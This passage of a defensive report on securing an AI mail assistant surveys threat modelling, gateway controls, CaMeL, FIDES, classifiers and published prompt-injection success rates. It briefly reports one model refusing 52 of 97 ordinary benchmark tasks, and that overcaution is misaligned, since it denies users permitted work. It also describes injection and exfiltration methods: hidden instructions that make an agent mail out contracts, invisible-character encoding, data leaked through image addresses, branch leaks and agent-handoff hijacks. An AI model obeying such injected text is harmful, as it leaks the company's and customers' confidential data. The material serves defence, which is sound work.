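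Averages also hide large differences between teams. One newspaper team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats, but those that rated the search as harder did. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that these teams had a better idea of how difficult the task was. Most students didn't realise how much they had missed, so a team's confidence is not a good sign that its list is complete.

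The students who looked at pairs of elements did worse than those who looked at one element at a time, so a wider view doesn't automatically find more threats. The instructions for pairs were more complicated, and those teams tended to draw larger diagrams. All the teams were more likely to find correct threats where data crossed a trust boundary, although many were unsure where to draw one. This supports the mail assistant's method of starting from the crossings, and the work of defining its zones.

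### Does following an asset help?

Tuma and colleagues compared eSTRIDE with ordinary STRIDE at two car-industry companies, with 15 participants in four teams. At the larger company, experienced analysts examined how a truck receives software updates. At the smaller one, engineers with little security background examined a rig for testing self-driving components. At each company, one team used eSTRIDE and the other used STRIDE.

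STRIDE and eSTRIDE produced correct threats at about the same rate per hour, but eSTRIDE found more of the high-priority ones. In the experienced company, 8 of the eSTRIDE team's 13 correct threats were high priority, compared with 4 of the STRIDE team's 12. In the less experienced company, the figures were 15 of 32 for eSTRIDE and 6 of 40 for STRIDE. With its extra focus, though, the less experienced eSTRIDE team missed two high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found.

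The study had only one team per method in each company, so differences between people could explain part of the result. Tuma helped design eSTRIDE and also judged which threats were correct, though company experts settled the doubtful cases. The study did not measure recall.

Each pair of teams worked on the same system separately, so the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many threats both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. In the experienced company, the teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, with 6 in common. That suggests a total of 12 × 13 ÷ 6 = 26 threats, of which the two teams together found 19. In the less experienced company, 40 × 32 ÷ 14 gives about 91, of which the teams there found 58. On this estimate, each team alone found between a third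 and a half of the threats.

The estimate is crude. It can be too low because obvious threats turn up on both lists, or too high because the methods direct attention to different places. A team can still try this on its own system by having two people list threats separately before they meet. If their lists have little in common, many threats are probably still missing.

### Threat models drafted by language models

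A language model could produce one of those lists with little effort, but how complete the list would be is largely unknown. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) proposes using language models to draft threat models for applications that contain a language model. In a first trial, the researchers described a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model even then. Its answer referred to the OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS, then let the researchers choose a framework and whether to analyse the whole system or one component. The answer didn't specify a method, such as STRIDE. The researchers had given the model vague instructions and had yet to ask security experts to rate the results.

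*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on assigning threats to STRIDE classes. Models adapted to telecommunications or cybersecurity didn't consistently beat general ones. Larger models usually did better, but not consistently or by enough for reliable threat modelling. The models classified threats that had already been described rather than finding new ones, so the results don't show how many threats a strong current model would miss in the mail assistant. A team that uses a model to write the second list should get its draft before showing it the first list, because otherwise any overlap could come from copying.

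### What a short list is good for

A longer list would catch more threats, but people have to be able to finish it. The newspaper system's diagrams had about 214 possible threats on average when the experts applied the whole catalogue to every element. At the students' pace, one analyst would have needed up to 26 working days for the largest diagram, whereas asking ten questions at each of eight boundary crossings takes an afternoon or two.

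Lists also help people who aren't specialists. In the third year of the newspaper study, the four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Before, they all assumed that some kind of login existed and gave no details, although the task explicitly included authentication. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions and monitoring of login attempts. This is weak evidence, because there were only four teams and they also had more time to get to know the system, but it is the change one would expect from a checklist. A published ranking also gives inexperienced people something to compare their own judgement with. In the study of the car companies, the less experienced STRIDE team gave only 32 per cent of its threats the same priority as the researchers did, against 73 per cent for the experienced team.

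Developers, auditors and customers can all use a code such as ASI03 to mean the same kind of problem, and a company with several agents can see which of them share a weakness. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says in OWASP's announcement that the agentic list "creates a shared language of the major risks". The codes are less useful for comparing defences. Palo Alto Networks says its products address all ten agentic risks, but a buyer with a mail assistant would still have to ask what those products check at each of the eight crossings, and whether they would notice the ticket system's copy.

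## Which controls hold even when the model is fooled?

An enforced control is a countermeasure that ordinary code applies outside the model, so the wording of a message can't change the result. A judgement-based control depends on a model or a person recognising something harmful. Enforced controls determine how much damage a stranger can do after taking over the mail assistant's model. Most of them belong in the gateway or the company systems behind it.

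### Giving the assistant less to misuse

OWASP's advice on excessive agency starts with removing tools the agent doesn't need, including ones left over from a trial, and giving each remaining tool one narrow job. OWASP warns against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command or fetches any web address.

The mail assistant needs five tools: read a message, search documents, save a note, open a ticket and reply to a message. A general function such as `send_mail(to, body)` would let the model write to anybody. With `reply(message_id, body)`, the code looks up the sender's address, so the model can reply only to people who have written in.

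OWASP also recommends that an agent access each system under the user's identity, with only the permissions the task needs, and that the system itself check every request. If the employee only wants a summary, the gateway can request a login token from the mail service that allows reading mail but not sending it. The mail service will then refuse to send anything for that task, even if the gateway has a flaw.

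OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential gives access to a system but does not determine what the agent may do there. The finance director's eight-hour token is an example. A token that opened only the board minutes and expired after the comparison would have been useless to the attacker that afternoon.

OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately because they reduce damage but don't prevent it. A rate limit helps against a flood of spam but not against a single email containing the customer list.

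The narrow `reply` function doesn't stop the most urgent threat either, because the stranger who wants the contracts is the person the assistant is answering. The code would look up the attacker's address, so the gateway also has to check what the reply could contain.

### One call through the gateway

Suppose a customer, Anna Weber, asks what a pump costs, and an employee tells the assistant to answer. The model's output includes a request to call `reply` with the number of Anna's message and a sentence giving the price. The gateway then runs this:

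```
function reply(task, message_id, body):
    refuse unless "reply" is in task.allowed_tools
    refuse unless message_id is in task.messages
    stop the task if task.tokens_used > task.token_limit
    recipient = mail.sender_of(message_id)
    for each text in task.context:
        hold the mail unless recipient is in text.readers
    mail.send(recipient, plain_text(body), task.employee_token)
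    log(task.id, message_id, recipient)
```

`task.context` lists every text the model has received during the task and who may read each one. The code that assembles the context keeps this list, and the model can't edit it. Anna may read her own message and anybody may read the price list, so the mail goes out.

Now suppose Anna's message contains a hidden instruction to include a rival's contract in the reply. The model requests a search, and the document store returns the contract because the employee may open it. The gateway adds the contract to the list with the sales team as its readers. When the model requests the reply, the gateway holds the email for the employee because Anna is not one of those readers. The gateway doesn't examine the wording, so translating the contract or hiding it in invisible characters makes no difference.

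The same comparison would stop the ticket that carried contract terms to a customer, but only if the code counts the customer as a recipient. The ticket system mails the customer a copy, so someone on the team has to know this and write it into the rule. To identify the sender, the code should use the address that the mail service has verified, because a message can name a separate address for replies.

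The rule applies whether or not the reply contains anything from the contract, so once the agent reads a confidential file, every later reply to an outsider in that task has to wait. If a task covers the whole morning's mail, the rule will also hold Anna's answer because another customer's message is in the context. Starting a fresh context for each message avoids that.

The 2026 survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* separates controls that track the flow of information from controls that check calls against a policy. The function above does both, since its list of allowed tools is a policy and its loop tracks the flow of information.

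### Why a permitted destination can still leak

Data can leave at crossing 7 through mail, images, links or any tool that makes a web request, according to Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The employee's panel should therefore not load images from addresses the model writes, and the browser can restrict the panel to a list of allowed hosts.

If the company adds a tool that opens attachments or runs code, the tool belongs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can reach only listed files and connections. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend a sandbox for an agent that writes Python code to analyse a database. They judge that it does not make the agent less useful, but data can still leak through the agent's analysis and charts.

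A list of permitted hosts has a similar gap, because it controls which machine receives a request but not who can read it there. If the list includes a file-sharing service, an attacker can open an account on it and receive the data there. A permitted host may also forward requests elsewhere, as the Microsoft service in EchoLeak did. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent is allowed to send e-mail, an injected instruction can put sensitive data into a plausible message.

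Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests a tighter limit, under which a travel assistant may visit only addresses that a trusted source has returned, not ones it has constructed. The model then can't append a contract to an address, but it could still choose among the approved addresses. If there are 1,024 of them and the attacker can see which one the agent visits, each visit can reveal 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Two visits could reveal a contract price that is a whole number below a million.

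### Suppliers, searches, output and spending

At crossing 8, the team can pin each software package by recording its exact version and file hash, so that the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. The gateway can also pin tool descriptions and disable a tool if its description changes after a developer has reviewed it. A matching hash confirms that the file is the one the team reviewed, but that file may have been harmful from the start. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place, so the team needs to review updates on a regular schedule. The team can't hash a hosted model, but it can ask the provider for a fixed version and repeat its tests before moving to a new one.

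At crossing 3, the search should apply the employee's permissions before it ranks anything, so that it returns ten permitted passages. If it filtered the top ten after ranking, it might return only three, and the employee could infer that seven were removed.

When the model's output goes to a ticket page, the code should turn `<` into `&lt;` so that the browser displays a script instead of running it. That encoding doesn't protect a spreadsheet, which may run a cell that starts with `=` as a formula. The code should therefore encode the text just before each use, when the destination is known.

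Spending caps work best in tokens, because many agents resend the whole context at every step. If the context starts at 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the model reads 480,000 tokens over 20 steps and 1,760,000 over 40, nearly four times as many. The mail assistant needs a cap for each task and a daily cap for each outside sender, since a single stranger could use up a shared cap and stop the assistant for everybody.

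### Keeping three abilities apart

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent into handing over private data if the agent has access to that data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Meta's Rule of Two turns this into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

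- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that send no data out, such as deleting mail.

The team can split the mail assistant's work into separate sessions, each with only the access it needs. Summarising the inbox needs outside text and private data, so that session gets no `reply` function. Answering a price question needs outside text and `reply`, so that session can search only the public price list. Sending renewal reminders needs contracts and outgoing mail, so that session reads nothing from the inbox. Answering a customer's question about their own contract needs outside text, private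 data and `reply`, so the gateway should hold the answer before it goes out.

Meta allows a session to change from one pair to another if the change blocks the attacker's path. For example, an agent can research on the internet first, then permanently lose its external connection and start reading internal files.

The rule is easy to check on a diagram, but it leaves some permitted sessions open to abuse. In the session for price questions, a stranger could make the assistant open 300 false tickets if it has a tool for opening them. Meta also says that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

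### Six patterns for limiting untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has taken in must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns and apply them to ten case studies, including an e-mail and calendar assistant.

| Pattern | How it works | Use on the mail assistant | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
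| Action-selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never receives their results. | The employee asks for a ticket, and code copies the message into it. | Mislead the person who reads the ticket |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text. | Search the price list, then reply. | Change the search terms or the body of the reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each item and returns a restricted answer. | One call per message returns "order", "complaint" or "other". | Put its own message in the wrong group |
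| Dual LLM | A planning model has the tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads the outside text. | The quarantined model drafts a reply, which the planning model handles only by name. | Corrupt the draft |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes the plan as a program. | The program extracts a question, searches and replies. | Change the values in the program |
| Context-minimisation | Code removes the user's words once they have become a query. | A pasted web page is gone before the model writes the answer. | Distort the query |

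For the e-mail assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that the choice and sequence of actions would very rarely need to depend on untrusted text, so a fixed plan should barely limit the assistant. That holds for "Send my manager today's schedule" but not for "Deal with the morning's messages", where the right tool depends on whether a message is an order or a complaint.

A fixed plan also doesn't protect the content of the reply. In the paper's example, a hidden instruction in an attacker's e-mail makes the assistant look up extra sensitive information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The plan allows a search and a reply, so the attack doesn't violate it.

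### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL closes much of this gap by tracking the values that go into each call. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced it, building on the dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, an attacker who can't change the plan can still change an address or file name that the quarantined model extracts. Debenedetti et al. noticed this flaw, and Willison accepts it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

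Suppose the employee writes, "Send Anna Weber the document she asks for in her latest message." The planning model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
message  = latest_message(sender="Anna Weber")
title    = quarantined_llm("Which document does the writer want?", message)
document = find_document(title)
reply(message, "Here is your document.", attachment=document)
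```

1. The planning model works only from the employee's sentence and the tool descriptions. Anna's message never enters its context.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line. It tags the message with its source, an outside sender, and with its readers, who are Anna and the company's staff.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns a title. Hidden text makes it return "Brandt contract" instead of "pump manual". The interpreter gives the title the message's source tag, because the title came from the message.
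4. The search returns the Brandt contract, which only the sales team may read.
5. Before the reply, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function. It compares the recipient with the readers of the attachment. Anna is not one of them, so the call stops or goes to the employee for approval.

If the title had been "pump manual", the reply would have gone out, because anybody may read the manual. Each value has its own tags, so this control is more precise than the gateway's list. The same program could summarise a contract for the employee and still send Anna the manual.

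Willison calls CaMeL the first mitigation he has seen that claims strong guarantees. He worries about its policies because somebody has to write and maintain them, and because people who get too many approval requests start approving everything.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program runs. The check translates the program into a model of its possible steps and tests that model against rules such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". It can also enforce rules about a whole run, for instance that the agent must resolve or escalate a ticket before finishing. If the program breaks a rule, the check rejects it before any tool is called and gives the planning model an example of the failure so that it can repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

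### What CaMeL costs

The original test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office tasks and 35 attacker goals. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), nearly all attacks were stopped, with comparable performance on the tasks. Newer measurements show a larger loss of performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several agents, protected each with CaMeL, and ran 949 attacks per model and setting.

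| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with hacking. On the 45 it didn't refuse, CaMeL lowered its success rate from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent.

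In the table, CaMeL lowers GPT-5.5's task completion by 13 points without improving its security. But the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that in larger contests, attackers who adapt have got past every leading model tested. CaMeL's guarantee covers those attacks too, so a company has to decide whether that protection justifies losing about one task in seven. The loss was smaller on a second benchmark of industrial tasks, where GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5 to 82.1 per cent.

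The evaluation also ran CaMeL without any policies on the data. The figures therefore measure how well it protects the plan, not whether it would stop the Brandt contract. Adding policies would improve security but probably cause more tasks to fail.

Most of the failures happened because CaMeL fixes the plan before it sees any data. When a result showed that another step was needed, the program had no branch for it. The morning's messages would cause the same problem.

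The few attacks that succeeded all exploited the handoff between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it also emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and adding code that rejects any instruction containing tool output. No attacks succeeded after that, but GPT-5.5 completed only 66.0 per cent of the tasks. The mail assistant and the payments agent would need the same separation.

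A program can also leak information through the branch it takes. Suppose the plan opens a ticket if the quarantined model answers "yes" to "Is this urgent?", and the customer gets a copy of every ticket. If the quarantined model has also read a confidential file, hidden instructions can make it answer "yes" only if the file mentions a merger. The ticket contains nothing secret, so its tags pass the check, but the customer can infer the merger from receiving it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that tags that follow data but ignore such branches are not enough for every plan. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, considers a leak of one bit per run unremarkable, since most systems that track information allow it. The mail assistant's team should worry more about a stranger who can repeat the attack with a hundred messages.

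### Labels that let the agent look first

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built by Microsoft researchers that also tracks labels but lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a set of permitted readers. Anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any piece is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. For example, a reply drawn from Anna's message (readers: Anna and the sales team) and a contract (readers: the sales team) may go only to the sales team.

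Two policies use the labels:

1. An agent may carry out a consequential action only if nothing untrusted has influenced the request.
2. An agent may send data only to people who may read it.

When a tool returns something that would make the context untrusted or more confidential, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model reads trusted results normally. It can also ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and the company's policy may accept that answer because it carries little information. For the mail assistant, the answer could be "order", "complaint" or "price question", and the planning model could choose its tools based on that.

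With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policies off, attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES, so its labels protect the agent only if someone writes policies that use them. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1, than a basic agent under the same policies. With the policies off for both, FIDES completed 6.3 per cent fewer tasks because of its extra machinery.

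*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that is built on top of it. Prudentia gives its planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid steps that would need approval. The model can also ask the user to endorse a whole message, so if a harmless e-mail lists ten jobs, the user answers once instead of ten times.

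They counted how many AgentDojo tasks each design finished without any human approval. These are the results with the model o3-mini:

| Design | Tasks finished without approval |
|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

On WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of attacks hijacked the basic agent, depending on the model and website. None hijacked Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. However, WASP's ordinary tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read what strangers wrote.

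The figures don't reflect one risk of endorsement, because Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will reject harmful requests. If an employee endorses a message that hides an attacker's instruction in invisible text, that instruction is trusted for the rest of the task. FIDES and CaMeL also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so they don't protect crossing 8.

The gateway's list of readers and a fresh context for each message are a sensible starting point for the mail assistant because they need no new planning software. If the gateway then holds too many harmless replies, the team can add variables and restricted answers.

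### The Agent Control Standard

A team that uses several agent platforms would have to rewrite its gateway rules for each one. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how a platform exposes hooks, which are points where other code can step in, and how policies written once can work through those hooks on different platforms. ACS launched in May 2026 as an open, vendor-neutral standard. On 2 September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received ACS as a donation, to extend its guidance towards enforcement while an agent runs.

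NHIMG, which covers the security of machine accounts, describes three layers. Instrument places hooks at events such as the start of a session, a tool call, or a memory read or write. Trace sends a record of these events to the company's monitoring systems in standard formats. Inspect keeps a current inventory of the models, tools and data stores in use. On the mail assistant's map, the tool-call hook belongs at crossing 4 and the memory hooks belong at crossings 3 and 5.

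The standard is young, and the roadmap in the ACS repository leaves support for denying and modifying calls until the last stage, after monitoring. A team should therefore check whether its platform can refuse a call through a hook or only record it, and keep its own gateway until the platform can refuse calls. Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification is also shortened to ACS, so a supplier who promises "ACS support" should explain which one it means.

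### Threats, controls and what remains

This table covers the mail assistant's 28 threats, with related ones combined. For mistakes in summaries, the enforced controls do almost nothing.

| Threat | Crossing | Enforced control | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gets the assistant to send out a contract. | 1, 4, 7 | The gateway compares the recipient with the readers of every text in the context. | A file has the wrong readers, or an employee releases a held mail. |
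| A ticket shows private text to the wrong people. | 5 | The gateway makes the same comparison with everybody who can read the ticket or gets a copy. | Nobody told the developers about an automatic copy. |
| A stranger's claim or instruction becomes a note. | 3, 5 | Code labels the note with every author in the context. | An employee confirms a false note. |
| A pasted web page contains invisible instructions. | 2 | Code removes characters that don't show on the screen. | The instructions are in visible text that the employee didn't read. |
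| An invoice supplies a false bank account. | 3 | Code takes bank details only from the finance system. | A fraudster persuades staff to change the finance record. |
| A search opens a file the employee may not read. | 5 | The gateway uses the employee's own login, limited to the task. | The employee's own rights are too wide. |
| The search returns a personnel file from a folder shared too widely. | 3 | The index leaves out personnel folders. | Somebody saves the file elsewhere. |
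| The number of results reveals secret files. | 3 | The search applies permissions before ranking. | Response times still give hints. |
| The gateway logs private details. | 4 | The log stores message numbers instead of text. | Other programs keep their own logs. |
| The model requests an action that no task needs. | 4 | The gateway has no function for it. | The attacker misuses a function that the job does need. |
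| A request or a loop causes expensive work. | 1, 2, 4 | The gateway caps tokens for each task and each sender. | An attacker uses many addresses. |
| A program runs the model's text as a command or script. | 4, 5 | Code encodes the text for each destination. | Somebody connects a new program and forgets to encode. |
| The panel loads an image whose address contains data. | 6 | The panel loads no images from outside hosts. | The employee clicks a link. |
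| A reply passes on a hostile link. | 7 | The gateway removes links to unlisted hosts. | The reply contains a fraudster's phone number. |
| A reply quotes an expired price. | 7 | Code inserts the price from the current list. | The model picks the wrong product. |
| A summary or an urgent ticket is mistaken. | 4, 6 | The gateway caps the number of urgent tickets. | Nearly all of the risk remains. |
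| The assistant reveals its tools or rules. | 6, 7 | Developers keep passwords out of the context. | An attacker learns the tool names. |
| A package or a tool description changes. | 8 | Code compares it with a recorded hash. | It was harmful when the team reviewed it. |
| A new model version has a hidden trigger. | 8 | The gateway requests a fixed model version. | The trigger was already in that version. |
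| The provider trains a model on customers' messages. | 8 | The gateway sends only the text that the task needs. | The provider breaks its contract. |

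## What do filters, model training and human approval add?

The mail assistant's gateway can keep a contract from going to a stranger, but it can't detect when a summary leaves out a cancellation, and it passes some decisions to an employee, who may choose badly. Judgement-based controls make an attack or a mistake less likely to succeed in these cases. Teams can measure this reduction, and AI companies now publish some of the figures.

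### Filters on incoming text and outgoing calls

The filters in this section are classifiers, models that label text as harmless or suspicious. An incoming filter would examine each message, document or search result before the assistant's model receives it (crossings 1 and 3). An outgoing filter would examine each tool call (crossing 4) and block those that look dangerous. The outgoing filter can compare the call with the employee's request, so it could flag a search for contracts when the employee asked the assistant to sort mail, even if the message that caused the search seemed innocent.

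Anthropic uses both kinds. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, "probes" inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, a classifier also blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. If each filter misses one attack in ten, only one in a hundred gets through when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten still does when the same attacks fool both. A team should therefore measure the two filters together.

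Filters also raise false alarms. Suppose one email in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless emails. Out of 100,000 emails, it flags 90 attacks and 999 harmless emails, so only about one flagged email in twelve is an attack.

The same problem affects published counts of attacks. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of all observed prompts. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts would report about the same rate even if there were no attacks. But false alarms don't easily explain the rise, unless Check Point changed its filter or the kind of traffic it watches.

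The team also has to decide what happens to a flagged message. The PromptGuard filter discards the whole e-mail or document, including the data the agent needed. In tests by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, an agent behind PromptGuard finished only 16 per cent of its users' tasks under one attack, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). The mail assistant could skip the flagged message and leave it in the inbox for the employee to read. If the flag was a false alarm, the employee would lose a minute but the company wouldn't lose an order.

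### Marking what outsiders wrote

Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In one version, ordinary code replaces every space in a stranger's message with a rare symbol, and the developer's instructions tell the model never to obey text that contains the symbol. Because the symbol appears throughout the message, a stranger can't end the marked section early by typing a closing tag.

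Marking adds little overhead and doesn't discard any mail, although code has to remove the symbol from anything the model quotes in a reply. But it depends on the model giving the mark enough weight, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its label. The team should run the same attacks with and without the mark before relying on it.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

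Model makers can also use instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to give instructions different weight depending on their source. The trainers write conversations in which two sources disagree, such as a developer who forbids discounts and a user who demands one, and reward the model for following the source with more authority. Tool results rank lowest, so the model should ignore an instruction in a retrieved e-mail and continue its task.

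OpenAI trained its small model GPT-5 Mini in this way and published scores from before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflict between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflict between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Difficult science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Share of chats judged better than those of an older model, o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

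The training made the model much better at resisting users who contradict its instructions, and slightly less pleasant to talk to. OpenAI says it also helps against prompt injection, but none of the three conflict tests in the table involves an e-mail from a stranger.

Training on more attacks does not always make a model safer. The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers ran two published attack tools against the same small model, collecting 7,132 successful attacks with one and 4,282 with the other. They retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with attacks neither had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11 of 40. Three of their four set-ups gave the same pattern. They think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in new words. A supplier that says it tested a model against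 thousands of attacks should therefore be able to say how many different kinds there were.

The PIPETTE method rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. The hardened agent finished 65 per cent of its ordinary tasks, up from 62 per cent, so it hadn't become safer by refusing tasks.

### Measured rates for current models

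The most widely used comparison comes from a public competition to hijack AI agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, turned the attacks into a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts.

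| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 per cent at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 per cent. The Claude models ran without their special protections against injection, while the others may have had some. Anthropic reports only models that contestants had not targeted, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. The low figures therefore come from attacks written against other models.

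Changes to the benchmark also change the rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0 per cent at 15 attempts in July, on an earlier and smaller version. By September, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the rate was 4.8 per cent. On the July version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 3.1 per cent at one attempt and 20.0 per cent at 15.

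TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, attacks succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time when typed directly into the chat and 2.94 to 3.77 per cent of the time when they arrived through tools and outside content. The mail assistant is mostly exposed to the second kind.

Attackers who adapt to a published filter do much better than fixed test sets suggest. PIPETTE's agents fell to fewer than 0.5 per cent of ready-made attacks, but attackers who had about 250 tries got into up to 10 per cent of 40 tasks that the researchers had chosen as weak spots. Anthropic's card has similar tests of Fable 5.1:

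| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no filters | Scenarios broken, no filters | Successful attempts, with filters | Scenarios broken, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Clicking through a graphical screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
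| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the second row, the filters stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would have succeeded, but a persistent attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, since the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. A stranger writing to the mail assistant would know much less about it. The test in the last row was too easy, because testers first wrote the browsing attacks against an older model. Its zero doesn't show what someone who had studied the filters could do.

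The model's weak points also differed between tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 did worst on graphical screens, with an attack success rate of 4.1 per cent at 15 attempts, and well on coding (0.3 per cent). Against attackers who adapt, it was much weaker on coding than on graphical screens. Tool use, the category closest to the mail assistant, had a rate of 0.0 per cent on the benchmark, but the card has no adaptive test for it, so that result isn't enough to treat the assistant as safe. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

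Fable 5.1 has a safeguard against helping hackers, and when a request triggers it, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened to about 64 per cent of the requests in the stronger coding test. Every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. The team should therefore log which model answered each request, because it may not be the one the team chose.

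Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A company might prefer a cheap model for sorting mail, such as Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched the bigger models against adaptive attackers in coding and on graphical screens, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

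Filters vary in effectiveness as much as models do. In an earlier test of its browser extension with Opus 4.5, Anthropic allowed the attacker 100 attempts per environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time without filters, 7.6 per cent with the old filters and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. The old filters therefore cut the success rate by a twentieth, and the improved ones cut it by more than four fifths.

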